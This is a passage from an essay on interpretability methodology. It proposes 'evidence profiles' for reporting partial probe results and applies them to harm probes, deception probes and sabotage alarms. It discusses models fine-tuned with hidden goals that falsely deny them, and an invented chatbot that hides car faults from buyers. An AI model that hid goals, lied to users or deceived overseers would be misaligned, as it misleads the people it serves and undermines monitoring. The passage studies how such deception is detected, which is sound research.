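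This gives a reason to treat A and B differently. "Text about lying" is a simple feature that the researcher can define without looking at A's errors and then test on new replies, but the list of exceptions for B predicts nothing about the next reply. If the model uses B as a signal of deception, it is better to call B an unreliable representation of deception than to invent a content for it. That would change if someone found a simple feature that explained B's mistakes.

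Probes for truth need the same scrutiny. Researchers have to label their data using settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, on these facts, "true" gets the same labels as "true and believed by most Westerners" or "true and easily verifiable online". A probe that fails on disputed questions might therefore be detecting truth imperfectly, or it might be detecting widely accepted opinion very well.

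Two properties can go together so closely in training that no edit can change one without the other. Harding thinks it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This is different from partly representing each, since both properties could fit the signal perfectly.

### A signal without a name

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, published in August 2026, Lee (2026) declines to say what a signal represents, although a probe can read it. The study tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had a problematic statement, three rewordings of it, and a coherent control. One problematic statement was about a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and one control was "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

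Linear probes at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 0.79 on cases held out of training. Classifiers given only words or characters scored at most 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5, and one given only the length scored 0.54. These baselines offer limited reassurance because the cases probably share few distinctive words, leaving a word classifier little to learn from. Every coherent statement was also a control, so the probe may have detected something other than coherence in the way Lee wrote the controls.

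Lee concludes that the activations contain information associated with coherence, but not that the model has a concept of impossibility. The four categories came from the dataset, and the model itself did not distinguish between them. It labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. The study also did not intervene on the signal to test whether the model's judgements depended on it. Lee would want evidence that the signal generalises to new systems of rules, appears consistently across subjects and models, and causally affects the model's judgements before calling it a concept.

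Lee also suggests that the signal might instead track something like "this statement resists an ordinary coherent reading". If so, the model may fully represent a broader kind of strangeness that includes impossibility, rather than half-represent impossibility itself. Bizarre but possible statements, such as "The mayor ironed her sandwich before the eclipse", would help to test this, because a probe should flag them if it tracks strangeness but not if it tracks impossibility.

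## How should a partial result be stated?

Lee could decline to name the signal in Gemma 3, but most researchers have to name what they find. "The model partly represents deception" could mean that the probe is inaccurate, that it tracks wording rather than deception, or that the model doesn't use the signal. An evidence profile is a set of scores for one claim, with a separate score for each of these issues. Researchers report the scores together instead of giving a single yes or no.

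The seven entries below are a proposal, not an established standard:

| Entry | Unit | What a blank leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | AUROC, or detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate | Probes may be unable to read the property at all |
| Probe selectivity | Percentage points above a control task | The probe may have memorised its labels |
| Margin over text | Percentage points or AUROC above the best text-only baseline | Wording alone may explain the result |
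| Transfer | As for decodability, on data from new sources | The result may hold only for the training datasets |
| Erasure | Performance lost beyond random removal, in the task's own unit | The model may not need the signal |
| Swapping or steering | Share of swaps that give the predicted answer, or change in behaviour at a stated strength | Changing the signal may not change the output |
| Range of conditions | None (a list of models, layers, datasets and prompts) | Readers cannot tell where the other entries apply |

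Each number also needs a sample size and a margin of error, because the profile grades the result without showing how certain it is. For a monitor, the report should give the detection rate alongside the AUROC, since the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had a high AUROC but missed most cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The list of conditions should include the instructions used to train the probe, because differences in these instructions explained most of the variation between deception probes in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments.

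The margin over text shows whether wording would have been enough to get the right answers, but not whether the probe relies on it. Where researchers can edit the text, Klein's measure is more direct. It is 0 if changing an unrelated attribute leaves the probe's score unchanged on average, and 1 if the change shifts the score as much as switching the target would. But it can hide shifts in opposite directions, which partly cancel out. After Klein trained the restaurant probes on data without the correlation between food and service, edits to the food opinion shifted the "service" score by a median of only 0.07 in the expected direction. The median shift was 0.25 ignoring direction, because the score rose for some reviews and fell for others.

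### Zeros, blanks and failed tests

Authors should include a row for each test that nobody ran, because few readers notice when a row is missing. They should leave that row blank, since a zero would mean that somebody ran the test and found nothing.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that control tasks check whether a probe's success is trustworthy but reveal little about its failures. It therefore derives a detectability threshold, which determines when a null result from a linear probe is meaningful.

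*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a failure unusually carefully. Sion tested whether a language model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Gemma 4 31B was given the rules of a small maze-like graph and answered A or B. Sion then used a probe on the activation just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected path. The graphs came in matched pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe got both graphs right, which would happen about 2.8% of the time with independent guesses.

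Before opening the test data, Sion registered a criterion that required the probe to beat four baselines. The probe got 2.0% of the 293 pairs right, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's own choice got 19.5%. Sion reports the hypothesis as "not met" and adds that this "does not demonstrate that the information is absent from every possible representation".

Follow-up tests on development data justified the caution. The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named, so it might well have missed the rejected path even if the model represented it. A better probe got about 69% of pairs right, but only two states were possible at that depth, and a control that found the chosen state and picked the other got 82%.

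Sion then redesigned the graphs so that elimination could not work and guessing would give 50%. The probe scored 47.9%. It also failed a positive control, a test on information it should be able to find, scoring 39.9% when 80% was required. Sion classed the result as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the control score rose to 88.6%, but the probe scored 52.1% on the rejected path, still not clearly better than guessing.

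The scores of 47.9% and 52.1% are almost the same, but they mean different things in a profile. The 47.9% is a blank entry, with a note that the instrument wasn't working. The 52.1% is close to a real zero, but only for that probe and that order of rules. The probe scored 70.3% when the rules that differed between the paired graphs came earlier in the prompt.

Sion's paper also has a table of the strongest conclusion that each kind of test permits. In slightly simplified form:

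| Test | What researchers do | What a success permits them to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Change the rejected path and hold the choice fixed | The signal tracks the alternative in this comparison |
| Reconstruction | Compare with simpler decoders that see only the prompt, the choice or the labels | These simpler decoders do not explain the signal |
| Computation | Vary how much search the task needs and measure what changes inside | The evidence is compatible with a particular kind of processing |
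| Intervention | Alter the suspected representation and measure the effect | It contributes causally, if the edit was selective |

Sion recommends registering the strongest permissible claim before the experiment. This is a good idea for any profile, because researchers then choose the claim's verb before an exciting result can sway them. The scheme is largely untried. Sion's experiments address specificity and reconstruction in one model on one kind of task, and Sion does not claim that they validate the table.

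### A harm probe and a deception probe

Two published probes, one for harm and one for deception, show what a profile looks like when most of the experiments test detection. Wang and colleagues trained the harm probe on Gemma 3 4B with prompts from Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the deception probe on ordinary falsehoods and tested it on versions of Qwen3.6 27B with hidden goals.

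| Entry | Harm probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 99.6% accuracy on familiar datasets | AUROC 0.995 on one pair of identical denials |
| Probe selectivity | | |
| Margin over text | Under 5 points for most pairs of datasets | 0.495 on the identical denials, where text alone cannot beat 0.5 |
| Transfer | Catches 29.5% of HarmBench and 34.2% of AdvBench; passes 84.6% of Dolly | AUROC above 0.9 for five hidden goals; 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others |
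| Erasure | | |
| Swapping or steering | | |
| Range of conditions | Three layers, base and chat versions, English prompts | Eight fine-tuned versions of one model, asked about hidden goals |

"The model represents harmfulness" claims much more than the left-hand column supports. The strongest sentence it supports is roughly: "A probe on Gemma 3 4B separated harmful from harmless prompts with 99.6% accuracy on familiar datasets, where word counts usually did almost as well, but it caught only 30% and 34% of the harmful prompts in two new datasets."

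The failure on new data also occurs in the base version of the model and in other layers of the chat version. On the base version, which has had no chat training, the same kind of probe caught 33.1% of AdvBench. On the chat version, it caught 38.4% in the middle layer and 24.0% in the first. Performance on prompts with the harmful words replaced also collapsed when the classifier was logistic regression or a small neural network.

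These results would not support the claim "Gemma does not represent harmfulness". The probe may have missed a signal that the model has, and the study did not test erasure or steering. Zhao and colleagues changed models' judgements of harm by steering, but their result does not belong in this profile's steering row because they used a different direction, read at a different token, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Their direction should have its own profile, with a steering entry and a wider range of conditions, since the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged even after fine-tuning had taught models to accept harmful requests.

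For the other probe, "the model represents deception" could become: "A probe trained on ordinary falsehoods distinguished false from true denials of a hidden goal with an AUROC above 0.9 for five of eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6 27B, and in one comparison it did so even though the wording was identical." This claim is much stronger than the one about harm, because the probe was not trained on this kind of falsehood and the comparison with identical wording rules out an explanation based on the text alone. It still does not cover intent, or whether the model uses the signal to lie.

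The profile also omits a comparison that a buyer would want. Asking each model whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well as the probe. The best baseline for a monitor may be missing from the table, so authors should add a row for any simple alternative they know of.

### Should the entries become one score?

Someone choosing among twenty monitors would like a single number. A seven-row profile takes longer to read, and two people may weigh the rows differently without noticing. An overall score would at least make the weighting explicit.

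But the entries have no common unit, so ranking probes by their average can depend on how each entry is scaled. Suppose one probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and swaps along its direction succeed 30% of the time, while another has an AUROC of 0.75 and a swap success rate of 60%. Averaging the raw numbers gives 0.625 for the first and 0.675 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, it seems fairer to rescale AUROC so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. The AUROCs then become 0.9 and 0.5, the averages become 0.60 and 0.55, and the first probe ranks higher.

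An average can be misleading even when all the entries are on the same scale. The following invented results are for three signals in the car dealer's chatbot, with every entry scaled from 0 to 1. The erasure entry is the share of hidden faults that the chatbot discloses after researchers erase the signal, minus the share it discloses after a random removal.

| | Signal X | Signal Y | Signal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
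| Decodability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Margin over text | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Transfer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

X and Y have the same average, but the researchers should describe them differently. For X, they could write: "A probe is good at detecting whether the chatbot is hiding a fault, even for cars the probe wasn't trained on, but erasing the signal does not change what the chatbot says." For Y, they could write: "A probe is only moderately good at detecting whether the chatbot is hiding a fault, but erasing the signal makes the chatbot disclose 60% of the faults it would have hidden."

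A harmonic mean or a minimum does show that X has a weak spot. Canby and colleagues had good reason to use a harmonic mean for edits to activations, because an edit that misses its target or damages everything else is useless. But a dealer who only wants an alarm doesn't care what erasure does, and should choose X. Both the harmonic mean and the minimum would favor Y because of the erasure test, which is irrelevant to that dealer's decision.

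Signal Z shows a worse problem. It has the same results as X, except that nobody ran the erasure test. If the formula ignores blanks, omitting the test raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8 and the minimum from 0 to 0.7. Counting blanks as zeros removes the incentive to omit the test but treats an untested signal as one that failed.

Strong evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaningful role to a component of a network just because it matters for behaviour, supports decoding and has a reversible effect. Such a claim needs an intervention that tests the role itself, however accurate the decoding is.

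Authors should therefore publish the entries separately. Readers can then apply a rule that suits their own decision, and the rule need not involve an average. Klein, for example, kept only the probes whose AUROC on development data was within 0.01 of the best, then chose the one whose scores contained the least information about the unwanted attribute. In a task of telling surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the subject's gender shifted the scores of the most accurate Qwen probes by 22% of the gap between the occupations. For the probes chosen by Klein's rule, the shift was 9%, and AUROC was 0.004 lower. However, the rule slightly increased the unwanted shift in a task about negation in product reviews.

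### Proposals for auditable claims

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) similarly recommends a "Validity Card" for each measure of a social concept that researchers build from text embeddings. At a minimum, the card documents whether the measure is stable and whether it adds anything beyond topic, style and other nuisances. Where feasible, it also reports how well the measure agrees with an independent one, such as expert ratings, and how well it predicts outcomes. Barez and colleagues propose testing interpretability methods jointly on faithfulness of attributions, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can interpret the result. Both proposals include stability, which the seven-entry profile covers only through its margins of error. Repeat runs belong in the profile too, given how much rerunning BERT's erasure experiment changed the result for fine part of speech.

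A profile printed in a paper will also go out of date. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Before the third study, anyone relying on either paper would have had no warning of the problem.

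Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a published result at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running every method on a random network or reporting results on randomly chosen examples as well as the best ones. An auditing system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If the harm probe's entries were on such a platform, another group could fill in the erasure row, and readers could trace a flaw in one dataset to every claim that relied on it. This would go further than Lin and Liu's disclosure norm, under which authors list their causal assumptions in the paper itself.

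The platform's obvious weakness is that it depends on researchers to do the work. Lan and colleagues concede that it would be much less useful without active participation, and they offer no evidence yet that researchers would take part. They do have precedents in biologists' agreement on the minimum information to report for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and in GRADE, a system used in medicine to rate the certainty of evidence. Gupta and colleagues note that GRADE keeps that certainty separate from the size of the effect.

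Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. For example, Wang and colleagues could fill the selectivity row with an impressive figure from a shuffled-label control, but readers would learn nothing from it about whether the probe follows wording.

### Objections to graded wording

Graded claims can be exact, though some readers will find them vague. Authors should avoid "partly represents", which is vague. The rewritten sentence about the harm probe is more exact than the original because another researcher could repeat the test and find that the 30% figure is wrong. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask authors to name the precise quantity they are estimating.

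The headline for a partial result can be short, as long as it keeps the limitation that would change a reader's decision. The original claim about harm has four words and its replacement has 40, so it is fair to object that people may not read such sentences. Most of the detail can go in the table, and the headline can be "Probe detects familiar harmful prompts but misses most new ones."

Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that "deception" is useful shorthand for the public and policymakers, and that technical language can obscure an urgent risk. They partly agree, and would let researchers keep the word if each study defines it. One possible definition is making false statements that increase reward while having access to the correct information.

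Hollinsworth and colleagues state their partial result well in the body of their paper. They target "knowing falsehoods" and accept any of three things as evidence that the model believes a fact: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model has been through training that it could do well on only by learning the fact. They also say they don't aim to detect statements that are misleading but true. But in the subtitle they write that probes "Catch Unverbalized Deception". Someone who reads only the title will expect the probes to catch deception that involves no false statement, such as changing the subject. "Catch False Denials" would have been just as plain and more accurate.

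A team can publish a single striking result without running another experiment, and use the profile to show which questions are still open. Gupta and colleagues make the same distinction between offering an observation as a hypothesis and presenting it as confirmation. Exploratory researchers may worry that a profile full of blanks will look like a list of failings. If reviewers demanded every entry, small teams would run fewer unusual experiments, and some would fill rows with token controls. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements for this reason.

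Sion's project shows that the distinction need not be a burden. After the registered test failed, Sion kept exploring and found hints that information about the chosen path is easier to decode than information about the rejected one. The comparison that best controlled for other explanations covered only 26 families of graphs, and Sion picked it after seeing the data, so the paper presents the difference as a hypothesis for a new study. The careful controls were also inexpensive, with a reported cloud bill of about $4 for the whole project.

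The most serious objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge with the example of tobacco. Risks from AI may be even harder to measure cleanly. Insisting on a complete profile seems irresponsible if a missed warning would do far more harm than a false alarm.

They reply that uncertainty can justify taking precautions, but not describing the evidence less rigorously. Suppose a probe flags an AI agent for sabotage, and such alarms are right 10% of the time. Stopping the agent to check costs $1,000, and undetected sabotage costs $1 million. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, far more than the cost of checking, so the operator should stop the agent. The operator gains nothing by also announcing that the agent "is committing sabotage". That claim would be wrong nine times out of ten, and staff would soon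 stop taking the alarms seriously.

Overstatement can also make people less careful, contrary to what the objection assumes. This often happens with detectors, because "the model represents harmfulness" sounds like a reason to trust the probe. An operator who believes that claim may switch off a slower filter that was catching the requests the probe misses.
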